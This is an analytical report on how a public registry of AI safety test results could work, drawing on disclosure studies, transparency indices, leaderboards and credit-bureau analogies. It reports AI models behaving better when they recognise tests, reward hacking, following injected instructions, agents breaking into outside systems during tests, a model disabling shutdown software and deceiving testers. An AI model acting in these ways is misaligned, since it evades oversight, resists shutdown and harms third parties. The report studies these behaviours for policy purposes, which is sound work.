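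However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In another study it cites, the effects varied in size and direction from model to model. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every model that passes behaved well only because it was being tested, but there is no general correction that a registry could apply.

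Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often the behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the registry's limit might be 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less in tests than in use, its real rate is 25%, so the pass is wrong. A claim that the model *can* scheme would survive, because it did so in the test. The claim that it rarely schemes would not.

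Running the same test more often gives a more precise failure rate for the test, but the failure rate in real use remains unknown. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, while in the other 10% it misbehaves as often as it would in real use. A hundred runs without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 3%. This model's failure rate in real use could be almost 30%, because only about ten of the runs showed how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

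A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it believes it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting on real people. Such a failure still shows that the model can misbehave in that way, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would do so in real use.

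A falling number of failures is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible and that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A registry user who saw a developer's new models pass tests that earlier ones had failed would have the same doubt.

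Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a registry accepts only passes and failures, such an evaluator has to leave the entry blank, and the model looks untested.

### What an entry needs to record

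An entry should give readers enough detail to compare one pass with another. AISI's July tests show what this could look like for one model:

| Field | Why readers need it | Entry for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | A later version, or another company's hosting, may behave differently | Mythos 5 |
| Safeguards and access | Filters can hide an ability, and tools can add one | Cyber filters off, internet access on |
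| Elicitation effort | A brief attempt may miss what a determined attacker would find | Autonomous work over many steps; some task prompts misconfigured |
| Runs, and runs with the behaviour | They set the upper bound on the failure rate | 43 runs, 9 with the behaviour; not independent |
| Scoring rule | It can reverse the verdict | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations |
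| Signs of test recognition | They weaken any estimate of behaviour in real use | Mixed evidence |
| Tester | Readers need to judge the tester's skill and independence | AISI, a government body |
| Date and expiry | Models and methods of attack change | July 2026; keep until a retest, then add the new result |

Evaluators already have guidance that covers much of this list. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, safeguards, number of trials, scoring method, uncertainty in the result and any sign that the model recognised the test. The provider matters because companies can host the same model with different settings, some of which reduce its abilities. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep the questions they use for adjusting prompts separate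 from those used for the published score, and to label practice runs and final runs in their logs. Those labels would help a registry count every run.

The tester field should also record who controlled publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reported that the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

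Some details should stay out of public entries. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice from Canada's AI safety institute for evaluators to state their aims and methods clearly but withhold material such as weapons-related test questions and successful methods of bypassing safeguards. None of the fields above requires publishing a dangerous prompt. A registry could store the full logs separately for approved reviewers.

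Expiry should work differently for passes and failures. A pass becomes weaker evidence of safety over time, even if the developer changes nothing, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use and attack a model. AISI suggested retesting after such discoveries and when a developer adds new tools, longer inputs or the option of extra training. A pass could therefore lapse after a fixed period or one of those events, whichever comes first. A failure remains true of the version that failed, and a fixed version can have its own entry beside the old one.

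## What AI developers publish about their safety tests

Most published safety results are far less detailed than the entry above for Mythos 5, and many models have no published results. Developers publish mostly by choice, and since 2023 several outside groups have scored their disclosures. The scores seem to have changed what some companies report. It is much harder to find a case where a published result changed how a company built, tested or released a model.

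### How many releases come with results

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific safety results for a named model, such as those from a jailbreak test, and ignored general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 releases (3.6%) had such a result. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, and the other 13 presumably mentioned safety without giving a result.

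Developers published safety test results at or before launch for only nine of the 31 models. A customer deciding at launch whether to adopt one of the other 22 would have had no results to read.

The percentage depends a lot on how models are counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the total includes 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and that SemiAnalysis didn't credit one model's result to its other sizes or versions. That rule is reasonable, since a smaller version may have weaker safeguards, but it lowers the scores of companies that release many sizes and don't test them all. A developer that releases a model in eight sizes and tests only the largest scores 12.5%, while one that runs the same tests on its only model scores 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against turning the percentages into a safety ranking, because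 companies name their versions and sizes differently.

The 3.6% also measures what an outsider can check, so a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Arab 48 notes that DeepSeek's public documentation describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. According to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part.

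No comparable count seems to exist for American developers, and SemiAnalysis didn't provide one. Comparing 3.6% with the long system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be unfair, because those cover some major launches, while the Chinese count includes every size of model and every research model. Counted the same way, the American share would probably be higher than 3.6%, but lower than the system cards suggest. In May 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted that safety reports often appeared months after a launch or not at all.

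Developers differ more clearly in what their published results cover. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three areas of cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. OpenAI published its judgement on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement even for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

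For outside testing, the Future of Life Institute compared eight American and Chinese developers in late 2025, using their documents and their answers to a survey:

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Whether testers may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The UK's AISI and Apollo Research | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | After company review; freely if they test the released model on their own |
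| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Google DeepMind's own staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed groups | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | Without company approval, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – |

The developers don't divide neatly by country. Meta is in the same position as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Z.ai's stated rule gives testers more freedom than Anthropic's. But much of the table relies on companies' own statements, and a permissive rule has little effect if testers publish nothing.

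### Whether OpenAI kept its hub up to date

OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) in May 2025 and promised to update it periodically. A mirror copy stored in February 2026 still gave 14 May 2025 as the date of the last update. The mirror may have lagged behind the original, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI stopped updating the hub.

OpenAI kept publishing elsewhere. By late November 2026, its Deployment safety site had system cards for new models and addenda for updated ones. In the card for the August update, OpenAI had to distinguish two versions each of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, because ChatGPT was getting the August versions while its coding tool, Codex, still ran the July ones. This level of detail is useful because a registry entry for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have referred to either version.

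Comparing models over time is harder with the system cards than on the hub, where a reader could pick one test and see how several OpenAI models had done. The reader has to open a separate card for each launch, and OpenAI may not have used the same test every time.

Criticism may well have prompted the hub. Tom's Guide described it as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously, and noted that the *Financial Times* had reported the month before that employees felt they lacked the time to complete tests properly. If so, the criticism changed OpenAI's reporting, but nothing about the hub indicates that the testers got more time.

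### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team started in 2023, is the longest before-and-after series on AI developers. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on.) The researchers score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses, including its training data, computing power and risk evaluations. They score openness rather than safety, so a company could gain points by publishing poor test results.

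| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

The averages appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the best scores in the index's first edition ranged from 47 to 54 and the worst was 12. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the project, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

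A year later the average score had risen by 21 points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributed much of the rise to companies that disclosed new information while taking part, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is the best evidence that outside scoring changes what AI developers report. But a company can answer a questionnaire by writing down what it already knows, without running extra tests, so the rise is very weak evidence that developers changed their conduct.

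The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index then fell by 18 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a loss of openness, which is at least partly right, but the researchers had also changed the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had said that future editions would adjust the indicators as the industry evolved.

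The four new companies could account for a good part of the drop. If they had averaged 20 points, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the fall among those nine would have been closer to 9 points than 18. But the newcomers can't account for all of it. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. The stricter indicators may explain part of those two declines, but measuring how much would require scoring the 2025 disclosures by the 2024 rules.

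Some companies also stopped submitting reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists six companies whose reports the researchers prepared themselves. These were the four newcomers plus Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before. The 2024 gain came largely from companies' answers, so a company that stops answering can lose points even if it publishes as much as before. Meta's score halved even though it submitted a report.

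Nobody can tell from these figures whether the companies would have disclosed less without the index, because the researchers didn't also track similar companies without scoring them. Other pressures were changing too. Copyright lawsuits, for instance, give a developer a reason to say less about its training data, regardless of the index.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the five companies it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, all ranked in the middle. It suggests that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the scores. A registry that worked the same way might improve the worst developers' reporting and have no effect on the rest.

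### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and the companies' survey answers, then grades them in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute published its first index in December 2024, covering six companies, and has since expanded it to nine.

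Anthropic came top in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, with a C in the first and a C+ in each one since. In the December 2025 edition, the panel saw a substantial gap between the three leading companies and the other five, but also promising steps by some of those five. It also noted setbacks among the leaders. For example, Anthropic's latest risk assessment didn't include a trial with human participants to measure how much its model helped them with dangerous tasks.

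WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the evaluators believed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Three editions of public grades hadn't prevented this. They might have slowed it, but that would be hard to detect.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Meta rose two places in the rankings to fourth and xAI fell three places to seventh. xAI answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, and said then that it had commissioned outside tests, but it didn't answer in 2026. Its fall could reflect worse safety practices, less information for the panel or both. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer either. Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, objected that the framework didn't suit a company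 that lets users download and modify its models.

Companies can also raise their grades by improving their written safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the policies could have been much better.

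Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can encourage companies to improve by affecting their reputations and giving them concrete examples to copy. They also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. A registry could help with fairly little effort by keeping every old version, although it would only record what companies promised, not what they did.

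### Private trials before a public ranking

If a ranking brings in customers, developers respond to it, but not always in the way its operator would like. The best documented case is Chatbot Arena, which ranked models on capability rather than safety. Its operator, LMArena, showed users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asked which they preferred. It turned the votes into a public ranking that companies cited in their advertising.

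*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names, and the copies got different scores, so part of the advantage of submitting many versions was luck.

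LMArena disputed much of this. It said that any company could test versions in advance, that it had described the practice publicly, and that it published a score only for the model a company released. It also argued that picking the strongest of several different models is ordinary product development.

That last objection has some merit. If the 27 versions differed in quality, choosing the best one gave users a better model. But if all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the top score would have been about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, as long as the company released the version it had tested.

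In April 2025, Meta advertised a high LMArena leaderboard rank for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta hadn't followed the leaderboard's policy as expected, and LMArena changed its rules.

The ranking changed Meta's behaviour, since the company built a version of its model that suited the voters. A developer could do the same with a safety registry by tuning a special version to refuse anything that looks like a test. Registry operators could make this harder by testing the model that customers get and publishing how many versions each company tried.

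### Safety scores from outside testers

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, some in a public practice set and the rest in a private set for official tests. Each model receives an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard, based on its replies to single prompts.

A grade can put pressure on a developer only if readers know which developer received it. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* replaced the systems' names with anonymous labels in an early Chinese-language version because the test was still under development. This is sensible when a test might be wrong, but it meant that customers could not act on the scores.

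The 2026 jailbreak benchmark from the same consortium measures how much safety a model loses under attack. Maple and colleagues define the *resilience gap* as

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

where NVR is the share of responses that don't violate the standard, first with plain prompts and then with the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The average gap was 7.57 percentage points. For the three smaller models it was about 21 points, a tentative figure given how few there were.

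The gap between a model's safety scores with plain prompts and under attack is easy to misread on its own. A model that is safe 99% of the time with plain prompts and 92% under attack has a gap of 7 points. One that goes from 80% to 78% has a gap of only 2, although it gives more unsafe answers in both conditions. Three of the larger models did better under attack. Maple and colleagues say this could reflect real robustness, scoring errors, or a tendency to refuse anything worded like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. A developer could deliberately train a model to refuse in this way, so a registry should list how often each model refuses harmless requests alongside its safety score.

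The jailbreak benchmark covered eight models, all open-weight, so it couldn't put much pressure on developers whose leading models are closed. MLCommons consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish, and employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia co-wrote the paper. This gives the testers useful expertise, but it also gives the industry some influence over what is published about its models.

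The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, is closer to a full registry than the earlier examples. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and says that it publishes every result. At launch, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Because Gray Swan decides what to test, a developer can't avoid a bad entry by skipping a test, which removes the main weakness of the voluntary registries described earlier.

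Gray Swan's results still have gaps. It had tested 54 models for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 for *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete a task. It had 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These gaps reflect Gray Swan's coverage and are not evidence of whether a developer was willing to be tested.

The differences on reward hacking were very large. These are the shares of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary scenarios, as given by Gray Swan and iAfrica:

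| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models span most of the range of results, so a registry that filed results only under the developer's name would mislead readers. The models' ranking also changes with the hazard. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Within 15 such attacks, two other Gemini 4 models followed the hidden instructions only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, the best results on the tracker, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed them 94.3% of the time.

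A model can score very well on a safety test and still fail. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. They broke the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, a person who tried 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of breaking it at least once.

### How independent the tracker is

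iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. It also publishes an independence policy and a way for readers to report errors. It has business with the companies it tests, though. It developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, and OpenAI used its contest platform to test GPT-5 before release. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of the committee that oversees its safety decisions.

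OpenAI's models then came top for reward hacking, which will make some readers suspicious. Nvidia's poor results are evidence against simple favouritism towards partners, and there is no sign that Gray Swan altered anything. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat. Another evaluator with access to the questions could check the scores while keeping the questions private.

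Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. It is much too new to have affected how developers behave. Over the next year, researchers could check whether models improve faster on the hazards that Gray Swan lists than on similar hazards that it doesn't. If models improved only on the listed hazards, that would suggest that developers were responding to the tracker, though they might be training for its tests rather than making their models safer in general.

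### Why developers have changed course

No documented case clearly shows a developer fixing, delaying or retesting a model because an outsider had published a bad test result. Developers have done all three, but they have usually given another reason.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users reported that the model had become overly agreeable, according to *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*. The complaints came from ordinary use and spread quickly in public, so they worked more like customer reviews than a safety test.

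Government requests have also delayed releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. Testing mattered in the GPT-5.6 case, but the pressure came from a government that wanted results before release, and no public registry was involved.

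OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. It had tightened those standards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Since then it has cut the training of frontier models off from the live internet and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These changes in conduct followed a public failure with an outside victim, which gives some support to recording incidents, but the attack would have been news with or without a registry.

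Improvements between model versions are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money or special access from DeepSeek. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail. It still disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown. DeepSeek may have responded to earlier outside criticism, or the newer model may follow instructions better. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

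It is similarly hard to tell whether METR's report of frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol led OpenAI to reduce cheating in later models. Five months after the report, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but the two groups used different tasks, OpenAI already knew about the cheating, and the Hugging Face attack had happened in between.

The clearest examples of developers fixing problems after outside tests followed private reports. In 2025, OpenAI said the US government's testing centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That year, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often it deceived people in tests. Anthropic said it had fixed the underlying problem before launch, and then published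 Apollo's warning in the model's system card.

In both cases the public learned of the failure only after the company said it had dealt with it. That order is often the safest, but it makes any effect of publication hard to see. The companies might have acted just as quickly if the testers could never have published. Or developers might respond faster to testers who are allowed to publish later, in which case a registry could improve developers' conduct even if it listed only problems already fixed. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly developers fix flaws reported by testers who are allowed to publish and by testers who are not.

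## The incentives of AI developers and registry users

Lenders don't always share accurate records, even when the law requires them to contribute. In Argentina, banks changed their ratings of some customers in the months before rivals could see the ratings.

### Ratings that changed before rivals could see them

Argentina's central bank started a credit registry in 1991. Banks had to report their loans and rate each borrower from 1 (safest) to 5. Ratings of 3 and above depended mostly on how late the borrower's payments were, but banks were free to choose between 1 and 2, and their choice was very informative. Of the borrowers rated 2, 21% defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6% of those rated 1.

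Until 1998, the central bank shared ratings only for borrowers who owed at least $200,000 or were already in serious trouble. That April it announced that it would soon share ratings for about 540,000 smaller borrowers too, and it began in July. For those three months, banks knew that rivals would see their ratings of these borrowers but couldn't yet see their rivals' ratings, so any unusual changes in that period can't have come from learning other banks' opinions.

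*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) compared borrowers just below a $200,000 threshold with those just above it, whose ratings other banks could already see. Among borrowers with a single bank, banks downgraded 3.5% of those below the threshold over three months, against 0.25% of those above it. Local banks, which tend to know their customers best, made these downgrades. Padilla and Pagano had described this temptation to understate the creditworthiness of good customers so that rivals leave them alone.

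Banks did the opposite for weak borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. They were 8.9 percentage points more likely to upgrade these borrowers from 2 to 1 if the rating was about to become visible. A low rating could frighten the other lenders into withdrawing their credit, and the borrower might then not repay anyone.

As a result, default rates for the two ratings moved closer together, and lenders learned less from the ratings. But Giannetti and colleagues found no unusual downgrades to 3, 4 or 5, where overdue payments limited banks' discretion. This is a reason for a safety registry to record the number of runs and failures rather than a contributor's overall grade.

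The upgrades are the more worrying precedent for AI. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An investor that contributed test results on a company it had funded would have much the same reason as the Argentine banks to describe a weak model as sound.

### Card companies that stopped reporting payments

A credit card company knows how much each customer pays every month, a positive record that helps rivals find good customers. Suppose two people each owe $3,000, and one pays it all while the other pays the $60 minimum. If their credit reports show only the balance and that the payment was on time, the two borrowers look the same.

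The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reports in *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data* (2023) that the share of card accounts with actual payment amounts on credit reports fell from 88% in late 2013 to 40% by 2015. One large company stopped reporting the amounts and others soon followed. When the CFPB asked six large card companies why, a few said they had seen others stop and didn't want to be at a "competitive disadvantage".

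The CFPB inferred from the companies' replies that they wanted to make it harder for rivals to offer better deals to their more profitable and less risky customers. It didn't investigate whether the companies had colluded. American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data* quotes a trade group that called the card market one of the most competitive and transparent in the world.

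Earlier research by the CFPB found that each card company reported payment amounts for nearly all its accounts or for none. Readers could therefore infer nothing about a customer from a missing amount and had no reason to treat it as bad news.

AI developers have little reason to hide the safety tests their models pass, but they could stop reporting the ones their models fail. If one leading company stopped publishing how often jailbreaks work on its models, companies that still did would look worse by comparison and might stop too. A voluntary registry would be less vulnerable to this if contributors had to fill in every field or withdraw.

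### Who joined a voluntary bureau

Information sharing grew rather than collapsed at PayNet, a private American credit bureau for loans and leases on business equipment such as trucks and copiers. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) followed 218 lenders that joined between PayNet's opening in 2001 and 2014.

Only 23 of them joined in 2001 and 2002. Most were large lenders that worked in many regions and relied on statistical models. They had less to lose from sharing because their existing customers already switched lenders fairly often. They also had more to gain because borrowers rarely switched in the markets they might enter, a sign that outsiders struggled to tell good borrowers from bad ones. Wells Fargo, an early supporter, said that somebody had to take "a leap of faith".

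Lenders that stayed out of the bureau then lost business. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving a non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, from the usual 3% or so. When the bureau's membership doubled, non-members lost about an eighth of their market share, and a larger proportion of their remaining borrowers paid late.

The sample includes only lenders that eventually joined PayNet, so it can't show how many stayed out for good, though many probably did. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016) puts the number of lenders in this market at somewhat under a thousand, of which just over 250 had joined by then.

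PayNet also offers some evidence of a conduct effect. Late payments by the same borrower fell by 2.4% after the borrower's file entered the bureau, compared with other borrowers in the same industry. Liberti and colleagues attribute this to greater discipline, but these borrowers also got more credit, which may have made it easier to pay on time. PayNet records both good and bad payments, so it is unclear from this result which kind of record mattered.

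### Why only contributors may read

PayNet lets a lender read other lenders' files only if it shares all its own, including old ones. Suppose sharing costs a lender 3 in lost customers, and reading one other member's files is worth 1. If anyone could read the files, every lender would do best by reading without sharing, so nobody would share. If only contributors can read them, joining is worthwhile once more than three others have joined. The early members still make a loss, so PayNet needed large lenders that were willing to wait for the benefits.

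The rule seems to have worked. In the 2016 study, member lenders expanded into more regions and industries when new members brought in records about a type of equipment, but non-member lenders did not.

A contributor could still cheat by sharing only some of its files. PayNet copies the data directly from lenders' computers, audits it, checks it against public records of collateral, and expels lenders that misreport. PayNet also hides the lenders' names and doesn't allow bulk downloads, so a lender can't join, copy all the data and leave.

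The same rule could give AI developers a reason to share failures with one another. If a developer learns that a new jailbreak works on a rival's model, it can check whether its own model has the same weakness. It learns much less from hearing that the rival's model passed.

Limiting access to contributors would shut out business customers and insurers, who have no safety tests to contribute. They are the users who could make a failure costly for a developer, so excluding them would remove much of the reason to expect the registry to change developers' behaviour. One solution is to let customers contribute reports of faults they found in use, and insurers contribute reports of claims. Both would then be reporting on someone else's performance, as lenders do when they report on borrowers.

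### Developers that report on themselves

When a developer reports that its own model failed a test, the report mostly hurts the developer, whereas a lender's report of a default mostly hurts the borrower.

Loan officers are in a similar position, because a bad loan can make the officer look incompetent. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that officers at one commercial bank didn't report bad news that reflected poorly on their ability. The bank regularly reassigned officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to be reassigned, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem did less damage to their careers than having a successor expose it.

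*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how test incidents at other AI companies became public after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August the press reported that one of Meta's models had compromised another company's systems during a test. In September Google confirmed an incident in one of its May tests, but only after a press report.

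Anthropic's disclosure fits the pattern among loan officers, since the Hugging Face attack had made it more likely that someone would look for similar cases. But the incidents had initially gone undetected, so Anthropic may have learned of them only when it checked its own records. Google could have had a good reason to wait, such as an unfinished investigation. Still, for about four months, nobody reading the public record could have distinguished Google's silence from a clean result.

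### What registry users would do with an entry

A business customer mostly needs to know how a model will behave in its own work. For example, a law firm that wants an agent to read its clients' email would look for the exact model version and how often it follows instructions hidden in a message. If the model failed the test, the firm could choose another model, stop the agent from sending messages or ask for a lower price. If it passed, the firm might give the agent more freedom.

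The firm has much less use for biological weapons test results, so customer pressure might do very little to reduce the most serious dangers.

Insurers need failure rates to set prices. Suppose an insurer covers losses from prompt injection, expects 20 attempts a year on a customer and thinks each successful one would cost $100,000. At the 2.3% attack success rate that Gray Swan found for one Gemini 4 model, the expected loss is $46,000 a year. At the 94.3% it found for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, it is about $1.9 million. Real attacks may succeed more or less often than test attacks, but the insurer would clearly want to charge different prices for the two models. It might well prefer a record of two failures in 300 runs to a simple pass.

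A regulator would want the most detail, including tests that a developer planned but never finished. It also has the most power to act on a failed test. It can demand a fix or more tests, or delay a release where the law allows it. A pass helps officials decide where to spend limited staff time, but they may treat it as clearance, which is especially dangerous if the developer chose the test.

Rival developers care more about methods than about whether a model passed or failed. A clear description of a failure lets them test and repair their own models, and their sales staff can cite it to customers. From a failure on a test of dangerous abilities, they can also learn how capable a competitor's next model will be. A pass is useful mainly as a standard to match, unless it comes with an explanation of how the safeguards work.

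Researchers would want every version of every entry, with dates and a complete count of runs. They could look for common causes of failure and use the passes to calculate failure rates. To study whether developers' conduct changed after the registry opened, they would also need records from before it opened.

### What a developer risks by sharing

The harm to a developer's reputation depends on the kind of failure. A model that fails a hacking test because it is very good at hacking might attract security companies, so the developer may be happy to publish the result. Safeguards that fail when a user rewords a request don't attract any customers, so developers have the strongest commercial reason to hide failed safeguards and deceptive behaviour.

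Liability makes written records risky for developers. If a model harms someone, a failed test dated before its release is evidence that the developer knew about the danger, though a pass could help show that the developer took reasonable care. Promises of confidentiality may not keep results out of court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to write less down, or not to run the test.

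Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold some details of a test, but usually not the overall result. Readers could learn a lot about how a company trains its models from the full logs, but little from a result such as 12 failures in 300 runs. Outside evaluators who work in a company's offices may also learn things nobody has written down, such as how its engineers approach a security problem.

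The risk of misuse is greatest between the discovery of a weakness and its repair. A registry could list the failure at once and hold back the method that produced it until the developer has fixed the weakness. That won't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell or promise one another. Sharing a jailbreak so that others can block it is unlikely to raise much legal concern. Sharing test results for an unreleased model is riskier, since they can reveal what a company will sell and roughly when. An agreement among developers to hold back any model that failed a test could be riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market.

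Some of these risks fall only on companies that take part. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational harm while shielding those that stay out.

### What developers already share with one another

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes similar obstacles. Companies share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage, and unclear law about what they may share discourages them further.

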